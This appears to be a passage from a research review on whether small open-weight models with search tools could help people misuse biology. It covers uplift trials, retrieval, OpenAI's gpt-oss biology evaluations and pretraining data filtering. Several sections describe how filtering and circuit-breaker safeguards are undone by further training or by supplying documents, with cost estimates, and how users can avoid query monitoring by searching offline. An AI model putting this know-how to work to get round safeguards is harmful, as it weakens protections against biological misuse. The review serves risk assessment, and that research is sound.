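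The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

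Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

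Many experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. This supports Jia and colleagues' claim that beginners can learn basic skills. Assembling DNA was much harder. Participants had to choose the right pieces and chemicals, and the models often suggested wrong ones. These errors were failures of specific knowledge and reasoning, and some of the best models then available made them. A small model working from memory would probably have made more of them.

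Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain the materials themselves.

### A trial with computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested only tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between access to AI models and access to only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks, each under just one of these conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

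Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as 4.16-fold, but that figure is a ratio of odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. These are some of the individual results:

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
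| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing pieces of DNA on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

Beginners with AI outscored experts on both question sets in the table, but they scored 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, below the experts' 32.5%. AI models working alone scored 49.2% on that test, so the beginners must often have rejected or misused good answers. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps a person.

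The result on the long virology problem is the most informative about memory. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the paper the problem was based on, and AI then made no measurable difference. They suspect that, with the paper supplied, participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding or recalling specialised facts, which is what a small model without a search tool does worst. But the evidence for this is weak, because the models did not receive the paper, some of them refused to help, and the researchers accidentally omitted a required part of the instructions they gave participants.

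The participants' accounts suggest that several demands mattered. When asked what had helped most, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. Only 12% chose spotting errors, although major errors were corrected more often in answers written with AI. Small models can explain common concepts well, so they could probably provide some of this help without recalling rare facts.

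The two trials used models from the same period, including several of the same models, but got very different results. The most likely reason is that on-screen questions mainly test knowledge and reasoning, while laboratory work also requires practical skill. A model can therefore greatly improve a person's answers but do little to raise their chance of completing the laboratory work. Few people completed the laboratory tasks, so the size of the difference between these two effects is uncertain.

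### Who and what the trials leave out

Neither trial measured the help that a small open-weight model gives. In the laboratory trial, participants could use only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and in the computer trial they mainly used models from the same companies. Frontier models have also improved since the trials. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the models beat all the expert scores on its question-based tests.

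A rough calculation suggests that current small models may be able to provide much of the reasoning that participants got from frontier models in 2025, but not the same recall of rare facts. If reasoning density kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have risen about 35-fold in the roughly 18 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2026. A new 30-billion-parameter model would then do as well on reasoning tests as a mid-2025 model with about 1,000 billion parameters. On the factual questions of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, however, 18 months of progress adds only about 2 points for a model of fixed size, whereas a 35-fold increase in size adds about 23. The reasoning estimate is uncertain because it extends the density trend well beyond the period in which Xiao and colleagues measured it.

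The trials also leave out skilled people. An earlier version of Brent and McKelvey's paper criticises safety tests for overlooking how much AI could help people with laboratory training. These people have the practical skill and often the materials, so they may lack only some facts and the solutions to some problems. In the vintage car example, the product of the five chances rises from 4% to 27% once practical skill and materials are certain. Supplying the rare facts would double the product in either case, but the gain would be 27 percentage points instead of 4.

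Skilled misuse is a practical concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments on dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not treat the cases as proof of an imminent threat, and legitimate research can look much the same. The article also reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons or will within two to three years. They were most worried about AI lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. The survey collected opinions and did not measure uplift.

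A small model's gaps in rare knowledge may matter little for a beginner, because a lack of practical skill stops most people first. The gaps could matter more for a trained biologist, although a biologist is also better at finding papers and noticing wrong answers. Researchers could measure the difference in a trial that gives beginners and biologists the internet alone, the internet and a small model, or the internet and a frontier model.

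## Testing a small model with search and other tools

Anyone who downloads a small model can connect it to a search engine, a database or a folder of documents. If such tools could supply every fact the model hasn't stored, its poor memory would not limit misuse. A mathematical proof shows that this is possible under ideal conditions, but real small models fall short, and how far short depends heavily on the task.

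### A proof about looking facts up

A model that can query a database isn't limited by how many facts it can store itself. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer any question about the facts in a database of any size.

The proof works by describing such a network. Suppose someone asks, "In which year did Mill Lane Bridge open?" The network answers in four steps:

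1. It recognises from the wording that the question is about an opening year.
2. It writes the beginning of a database query for opening years.
3. It copies the bridge's name from the question into the query.
4. When the database returns a year, it copies the year into the answer.

The bridge doesn't need to have appeared in the model's training data, because copying works the same way for any name. Adding a million bridges to the database therefore requires no extra parameters. The model must still recognise each kind of question, so its size depends on the number of attributes, such as opening year, length or designer. The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, so doubling the attributes might require up to four times as many parameters.

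The same network works with any database that has these attributes. Replacing a list of Norwegian bridges with a list of Japanese ones changes what the model can answer without any retraining, so a factual quiz of the model alone can't measure what it can answer with a database.

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will produce it. Houliston and colleagues therefore trained small models on tables of invented people, as in their memorisation experiment, but now required them to query a database and use its reply. When the tables were small, the models still memorised them, and on a new database they did worse than a model that always gave the same answer. When the tables held about 1,000 facts, the models switched to writing proper queries, which also worked on databases they had never seen.

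Beyond that point, the number of parameters needed stayed nearly constant. Without a database, memorising a million facts would take roughly 8 million parameters at the rate they measured. The switch probably happens because memorising gets harder as the table grows, while the rule for writing a query stays the same.

Models that have already had general training learn to query much faster. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and these learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps once the set of facts was large enough. Learning to query hardly changed the models' general abilities, whereas memorising the same facts had weakened those abilities. The main drawback of querying is that it is slower, because the model has to write a query and wait for a reply before it can answer.

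### How much of the gap a search closes

The theorem assumes that the database is correct and complete, and that every question follows a known format and names the thing it asks about. Real sources rarely meet these conditions for obscure facts, as the errors Li found in Wikidata show.

A simple formula shows what happens when searches sometimes fail. If a model knows a fact with probability p, and finds a fact it doesn't know with probability s, its chance of having the fact is:

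p + (1 − p) × s

If a large and a small model search equally well, the gap between them shrinks to (1 − s) times its original size. The gap disappears only when s is 100%, the case the theorem covers.

The table applies the formula to tier 5 of Li's test, which contains the most obscure facts on which GPT-5.5 still did well. The first row shows the models working from memory. The last two columns give the chance that a model has all the facts for a question that combines three of them, assuming the facts are independent.

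| Share of missing facts found | gpt-oss-20b, one fact | GPT-5.5, one fact | gpt-oss-20b, three facts | GPT-5.5, three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 95% | 0.03% | 86% |
| 50% | 54% | 98% | 15% | 93% |
| 80% | 81% | 99% | 54% | 97% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.8% | 87% | 99% |

Search helps the small model far more than the large one, because the small model is missing more facts. With a search that finds 95% of missing facts, gpt-oss-20b would do about as well as GPT-5.5 does from memory. With a search that finds half of them, a wide gap would remain on questions that combine several facts. The calculation favors the small model, because it assumes that the model searches as well as the large one and always detects when it is missing a fact.

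### Models built to look facts up

Researchers were using retrieval to make up for small model size before chatbots became popular. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced RETRO, which retrieves text from a huge database while it predicts words. On certain datasets it did as well as ordinary models with ten times as many parameters. *Atlas* (2022) described an 11-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones, including Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, on general-knowledge questions. The comparison favoured Atlas somewhat, because its developers fine-tuned it on 64 example questions, while the other models were only given examples in their prompts.

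Both of these models could still memorise facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, instead trained models to look facts up in a database. They used a helper model to mark 54.6 million facts, such as a person's date of birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. During training, their models learned to write a query for each fact. The fact itself didn't count towards the prediction error, so training did little to make the models memorise it.

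They tested the result in three ways. FactScore is the percentage of statements in biographies written by the model that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes factual sentences, and in the part of PopQA they used, it answers questions about little-known subjects.

| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
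| Model trained to use the database | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same model with the database disconnected | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | no figure |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

With its database, the small model nearly matched Llama 2 7B on two of the tests and easily beat it on the third, even though Llama 2 7B has about 18 times as many parameters. The size of the effect is plausible, because storing 54.6 million facts in weights would take between 0.4 billion and 3.7 billion parameters at the rates that Houliston et al. and Lu et al. measured.

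Even with the database, about two-thirds of the statements in the small model's biographies had no support in the trusted source. A database helps only when the model looks up the right entry and uses the result correctly. This one covers only simple facts about people, places and things. Zhao and colleagues note that errors in the database and loose matching of queries to entries can also cause false answers.

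The best form of retrieval also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues compared two 355-million-parameter models, one that queries the database and an ordinary one that received four Wikipedia articles with each question. The database model scored higher on PopQA (52.0 to 37.5), but the model with articles scored higher on T-REx (75.8 to 58.7). T-REx takes its wording directly from Wikipedia, so the right article is unusually easy to find.

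### Memory banks made of parameters

Other designs keep facts in parameters but move them out of the main network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek built with Peking University. An ordinary model needs several layers to link the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" to one particular person. Engram instead uses each run of two or three tokens to look up stored numbers in a huge table, and adds those numbers to the model's calculation if they fit the context.

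When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model therefore needed the table for most of its factual recall but could still mostly use a text it was given. The test may exaggerate this difference, because the model always had the table during training.

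Engram doesn't let a model of a given size store many more rare facts. A mixture-of-experts model scored 19.2% on PopQA, and a version with Engram of the same total size scored 19.4%. The score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose more, from 50.9% to 55.9%. Engram's main advantage is that its table can be kept in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on a graphics card. Cheng and colleagues attached a table with 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, and the model ran only 2.8% slower. They didn't measure its knowledge in this test. At 16 bits per parameter, the table would take up 200 gigabytes, more memory than most home computers have.

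DeepSeek has since used Engram in an open-weight model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in the main network and 196 billion in Engram, of which it activates between 8 and 16 billion for each token. DeepSeek reports that even with this much storage, the model trails the largest ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) sort knowledge by topic instead. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, they divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, split each into 16 narrower ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Topics have their own blocks of parameters, and the model fetches only the blocks that match a question. Training on one topic leaves the blocks for unrelated topics unchanged, which helps protect rare facts from being overwritten.

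A model with 160 million parameters scored 34.1% on tests that need specific knowledge. It scored 40.3% when it could fetch 18 million more parameters from a memory bank of 4.6 billion, close to the 40.9% scored by an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. The gain was largest for rare facts. With a larger memory bank, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements rose from 17% to 83%.

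Pouransari and colleagues also added memory banks to finished open-weight models, including a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, whose accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 1.7% to 49.2%. Training the bank took 1.1 trillion tokens of text, so few individuals could afford to copy this approach. But it shows that a model's size on release doesn't permanently limit how much it can recall.

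The storage bound still applies to both designs because their tables and banks consist of parameters. A safety rule based on size should therefore count those parameters too. Apple's 160-million-parameter model, for example, could draw on nearly 4.8 billion parameters in total.

### The same documents for models of different sizes

Pouransari and colleagues also ran a fairly direct test of whether retrieval removes the advantage of size. They gave documents to models of three sizes, using the same search method for each, and compared the results with those of their memory banks. These are the scores on tests that need specific knowledge:

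| Parameters in the main model | No retrieval | General web documents | Wikipedia documents | Memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32.8% | 32.6% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| 410 million | 38.5% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| 1.4 billion | 46.9% | 46.1% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Simply adding documents to the models' input did almost nothing to close the gap between the smallest and the largest. Wikipedia documents raised all three models' scores by two or three points, so the gap stayed at about 14 points. Documents from the general web lowered all three scores slightly, even though that collection was thousands of times larger.

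These models were tiny, and nobody had trained them to use documents or to search again after a poor result. Some of the tests also involve everyday reasoning, which documents can't supply. Pouransari and colleagues acknowledge that models that have learned to follow instructions could be given a better retrieval system.

### Small models trained to search

Current search agents choose their own queries, open pages, and decide when to search again. Several tests measure how well they do this. BrowseComp has 1,266 hard questions whose answers a model must find on the web, and BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart. GAIA consists of tasks for a general assistant, many of which need web research. xBench-DeepSearch tests long searches.

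*Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) compared NestBrowse-4B, an agent with 4 billion parameters, with larger ones:

| Agent | Parameters | Tools | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NestBrowse-4B | 4 billion | text browser | 22.4 | 28.4 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 8 billion | search, open a page | 15.7 | 32.0 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
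| WebSailor-32B | 32 billion | search, open a page | 10.5 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| WebSailor-72B | 72 billion | search, open a page | 12.0 | 30.1 | 55.4 | 55.0 |

NestBrowse-4B beat WebSailor-72B on three of the four tests, but it had a more capable browser, so its lead doesn't show that size is unimportant. The other three agents all had the same kinds of tools. WebExplorer-8B beat WebSailor-72B on both BrowseComp tests but lost by 5.4 points on GAIA and 1.3 on xBench-DeepSearch. Within the WebSailor family, more than doubling the number of parameters raised scores by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Differences in training and tools evidently affected these scores more than a large difference in size did.

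A Chinese model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as NestBrowse-4B. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports 69.9 on GAIA and 75.0 on xBench-DeepSearch, level with many larger research agents and well above other small models with tools. The model's predecessor was the same size but scored much lower, so the improvement came from better training. A model this small can store very few obscure facts, so it must have found most of what it needed by searching.

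Larger models still do clearly better on the hardest searches. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, of which it activates 11 billion. The model correctly answered 66% of 200 sampled BrowseComp questions, about three times NestBrowse-4B's score. The two agents had different tools and limits, so size can't explain all of the difference.

A fairer comparison would give every model the same tools and documents. BrowseComp-Plus does this with 830 of the BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. *Jais 3* (2026) explains that the model can search the collection and read whole documents, and has at most 100 turns to find the answer. The paper uses this version for models with up to 36 billion parameters. It cautions that scores on the ordinary BrowseComp aren't strictly comparable, because the software around each model differs.

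Small models can also do well with scientific literature. BioASQ is a competition in answering biomedical questions, and *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes one team's entries. The team's small system combined answers from three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. In one round it ranked 9th on questions with short factual answers, while the team's system built on large commercial models ranked 15th. The small system's other rankings in the competition ranged from 3rd to 36th. The questions are harmless and have published answers, so the results show that small models can find and extract biomedical facts, but not that they can plan or correct laboratory work.

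### What a search tool does not supply

A model with a search engine still has to know what to search for. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed as crowds walked across it. An engineer who wanted to understand the problem could search for its technical name, "synchronous lateral excitation". A model that doesn't know the term might search for "bridge wobbles when people walk" and find mostly news stories. If one of them mentions the term, the model can search again using it. Each extra search is another chance to make a mistake, and a model with more stored knowledge needs fewer of them.

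Sources also disagree. One local history might say that a bridge opened in 1887, the year workers finished it, and another 1889, the year of the ceremony. Someone who knows how such records are made can often tell which date answers the question. A small model has less background knowledge to judge by, although it can look for a third source. Tests with one short correct answer are a poor measure of how well a model chooses between conflicting sources. But Pouransari and colleagues saw slight losses with general web documents, which shows that poor material can cancel the benefit of retrieval.

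Combining many documents is also difficult because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In the BrowseComp tests of Step 3.5 Flash, the software had to shorten the text when it reached about 72,000 tokens, for example by discarding what the model had already found. Dividing the work among several agents raised the score on the 200-question sample only from 66% to 68.5%.

Mistakes also accumulate. If a model interprets each document correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will interpret all of a set of ten documents correctly about 60% of the time. At 90% per document, the figure falls to about 35%. A small model that is nearly as good as a large one on a single page can therefore do much worse on a long project, unless it checks its work.

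Finally, a model will search for a missing fact only if it detects that the fact is missing. Step 3.5 Flash's developers attribute its weaker results on open-ended research to shallow searching and a tendency to rely on its stored knowledge. The same tendency would cause more errors in a small model, whose stored knowledge is worse. On Li's tier 5 questions, for example, gpt-oss-20b usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

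Developers can at least partly train this habit away. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) aims to teach small models to search for answers instead of guessing. Its instructions for summarising search results require a model to use only what the documents contain, and to report when they contain nothing relevant. The database in Zhao and colleagues' experiment makes missing information easier to detect, because it returns no entry when nothing matches closely enough. A web search almost always returns something, so the model has to recognise when the important page is missing.

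### OpenAI's biology tests with web browsing

The search benchmarks are harmless, and most have answers that somebody has already published. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, from August 2025, came closer to the question of misuse. It tested gpt-oss-120b, which at about 120 billion parameters is not a small model, in a version that could browse the web and that OpenAI had adapted to be as capable in biology as possible. OpenAI compared it with o3, one of its own closed models, and with open-weight models from three Chinese developers. It used four tests of its own:

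| Test | What a model has to do | Expert reference score | Adapted gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median expert) | below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | below |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two |
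| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about biological threats | about 20% | above |

The model did best where it had to recognise or write out information, and worst where it had to work out why a procedure had failed. OpenAI attributes most of the model's gains in biology to browsing and to this version's lack of refusals. The released version scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused them all. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help on the tacit-knowledge test.

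TroubleshootingBench helps show the limits of search. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then introduced mistakes. OpenAI reports that every model, including o3 with browsing, scored below the 80th percentile of the 12 experts who took the test. The lack of online documents can't fully explain these scores, because the models also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain the ProtocolQA answers, so the models had to do some of the diagnosis themselves.

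The o3 model scored higher than gpt-oss on all of these tests except the one for tacit knowledge, where gpt-oss led by one point. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and between 3 and 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than five times as many as gpt-oss-120b. But OpenAI hadn't adapted R1 for biology, and it warns that R1's browsing set-up made the comparison less certain.

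OpenAI sets a "High" threshold for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached it. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore judged that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance it. The 2026 conference version of the study describes the net new harm from release as limited.

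This conclusion is about added risk, so it depends on which other models are available. OpenAI tested most of the competing open models without browsing and adapted none of them, so they were probably more capable than their scores showed. If so, gpt-oss added less risk than the comparison indicated, but the overall risk from open models was greater. OpenAI warns that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level of risk even if each one added only a little.

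The study offers only indirect evidence about small models. OpenAI chose to adapt gpt-oss-120b because it is more capable than gpt-oss-20b, so the smaller model probably added less risk at the time. Without browsing, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered 6.7% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI expects browsing to reduce factual errors, but the study doesn't measure how much browsing would narrow the gap between the two models in biology. OpenAI also suggests that even small open-weight models could reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

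### Protection depends on what is published

If a small model can find most public facts, its poor memory limits misuse mainly when a task requires facts that its tools can't reach. Some of these facts are unpublished, like the procedures in TroubleshootingBench. Others are in databases that require permission, or are known only to a few specialists. To answer some of OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, a person would have to track down the researchers who wrote a paper.

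Restricting access to documents could work better against small models than against large ones. If a publisher withdraws a document, a small model that relies on search can no longer get it from that publisher, while a large model that learned its contents during training may still recall them. This advantage disappears if other websites keep copies or if a user gives the model a saved copy.

The company that runs an online search service could also block certain queries or report suspicious ones. A user can avoid this by keeping the documents on their own computer, where the model can search them offline. The Wikipedia collection that Pouransari and colleagues searched takes up only 21 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

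Developers who use separate memory banks could publish the main model and withhold some of the knowledge. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the most relevant sixteenth of a memory bank, a model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. They call the result preliminary and did not test whether a user could restore the facts by supplying documents.

An evaluator should specify which tools and documents a model had during a test. The same small model can score differently when it works from memory, with a public search engine, or with a specialist's private files, and only the last two scores measure what it can do for someone with those sources.

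## Testing a model whose hazardous knowledge was removed

A small model may fail a quiz on a hazardous subject because it has too few parameters or because its training text contained little about the subject. Researchers can separate the two causes by training two models of the same size, one on ordinary text and one on text from which they have removed the documents on that subject, a method called data filtering. If only the first model passes the quiz, the second failed because of the missing documents, not its parameter count.

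The fullest experiment of this kind comes from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

### How the filter works

Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large AI model would have been expensive, so the filter started with a simple word search. An AI model read about 15,000 research papers on sensitive biological subjects and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Software then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two and went straight into the training text.

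In a second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents can estimate how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted material. This saves some harmless documents from removal, such as a news story that happens to use two of the listed terms. The researchers set the classifier to remove doubtful cases too, because they preferred losing some harmless text to missing hazardous text.

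The researchers tested the word list alone and the list followed by the classifier, in both the main training and a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The list alone removed 8.4% of documents from the main training and 9.4% from the final stage. All the models still trained on the same amount of text. Building the two-step filter and running it on the text for both stages of training took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

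### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological hazards. A model can score 46% on the public version just by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together, and evaluators measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

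| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

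The filtered models scored at or barely above chance when the options were hidden, but clearly above chance on the multiple-choice version. After the usual correction for guessing, the unfiltered model could answer at most 24% of those questions and the filtered models 12% to 16%. Some of what remained was probably skill at eliminating poor options, because it mostly disappeared when the models couldn't compare the options.

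Scores hardly changed on the four general tests, which cover school and university subjects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions. The filter therefore removed much of one field's knowledge without measurably harming the models' use of language. But these models were trained only to predict text and lacked the training that current models receive to reason at length, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether filtering affects difficult reasoning.

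### The unfiltered model was the same size

The unfiltered model also had 6.9 billion parameters, which was enough to learn some of the material. A model of about that size can learn more. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology test, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model in the original WMDP paper scored 65.5%.

A rough calculation suggests why the model's size was no obstacle. The researchers had about 24,000 papers on the sensitive subjects, or some 150 million tokens (perhaps 115 million words). The knowledge in them would take up 40 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model, at the rates used earlier for the bridge papers (0.7 bits of knowledge per word and 2 bits per parameter). The model had enough room even if the true figure is several times higher.

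The result rules out the claim that a model with 7 billion parameters is too small to learn hazardous biology at all. It doesn't show that a model this size would learn the field's rarest details. Most WMDP questions seem to ask about fairly common facts, and the unfiltered model still got more than half of them wrong.

Filtering training data also makes low scores from released models harder to interpret. OpenAI said it filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). If gpt-oss-20b does badly on a hazard quiz, the cause could be its size, the filter or both. Another developer's unfiltered model with 20 billion parameters might know much more. Outsiders often can't check whether filtering caused a low score, because model cards tend to leave out how much data the developer filtered, as *Open Technical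 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out.

### Giving the documents back

O'Brien and colleagues next tested how well filtered models do with access to the missing information. They had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models answered the questions with and without the relevant abstract, and both did well when given the abstract.

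Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a text and use the information in it. This would be expected if facts and skills are largely separate. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a filtered model's poor memory that it would be useless to someone who has the documents.

The test was easy, though. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract, so a model mainly had to find the answer there. They did not test whether the filtered models could combine several papers or work out why an experiment had failed, tasks that depend more on background knowledge. They also note that a person who can give a model the right document could usually read it themselves, so the uplift may be small.

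A different safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the abstracts. Developers apply it after training to scramble a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It works well alongside filtering, but even harmless further training weakened it. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the same training. None of the defences held when testers both trained a model further on the subject and supplied it with documents.

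### Training the facts back in

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it on the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this further training. But the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model after about 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens of text on the sensitive subjects.

Houliston and colleagues help explain why this is slow. When they trained existing models to memorise invented facts, the number of training steps needed rose with the number of facts. The same models learned to look facts up in a database in fewer than 20 steps, and larger databases did not require more. Memorising also changed the models' responses to unrelated prompts, and even the larger models lost some general ability beyond about 10,000 facts.

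Someone who wants a small model to use a large body of missing facts would therefore do better to supply the documents than to retrain it. The two results in *Deep Ignorance* fit this. Long retraining left a gap, while a single abstract was enough for a good score, although the two tests used different questions.

Reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter is slow, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation would cost less than $100. They assume that the 305 million tokens are enough to restore the lost performance, which is more pessimistic than the original result. The true cost may therefore be somewhat higher, but it would still be too low to deter a determined person.

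Their estimate assumes that a suitable collection of documents already exists. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding the data may be the harder part. The WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are deliberately fairly harmless. Assembling hazardous material could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expertise. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

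Filtering gives much less protection when the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained the filtered models on the removed proteins. This restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. These models predict properties of proteins and don't answer questions, and the researchers stress that the models' scores don't measure an ability to cause harm.

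*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found even faster recovery in language models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Its largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted about 3,000 times as much text.

The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts every word in a paper, and many of those words depend on style and common vocabulary. A model could learn how medical papers are written long before it learns what they found. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. A claim that a filter "survives" or "fails" after a certain amount of training therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

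Glarou and Jaggi also slowed recovery by regularly adjusting the model during its original training to make some of the removed medical documents less probable. Matching the unfiltered model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the original training text.

### Filtering at different sizes

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model whose size they don't give. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing, which scores 25%, shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its performance on general knowledge, coding and prose did not drop significantly.

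This effect is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge to begin with. With scores corrected for guessing, it could answer at most 12% of the questions, and the filtered model 8%. The researchers did not test whether further training would close the gap.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering whole documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead left it about as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

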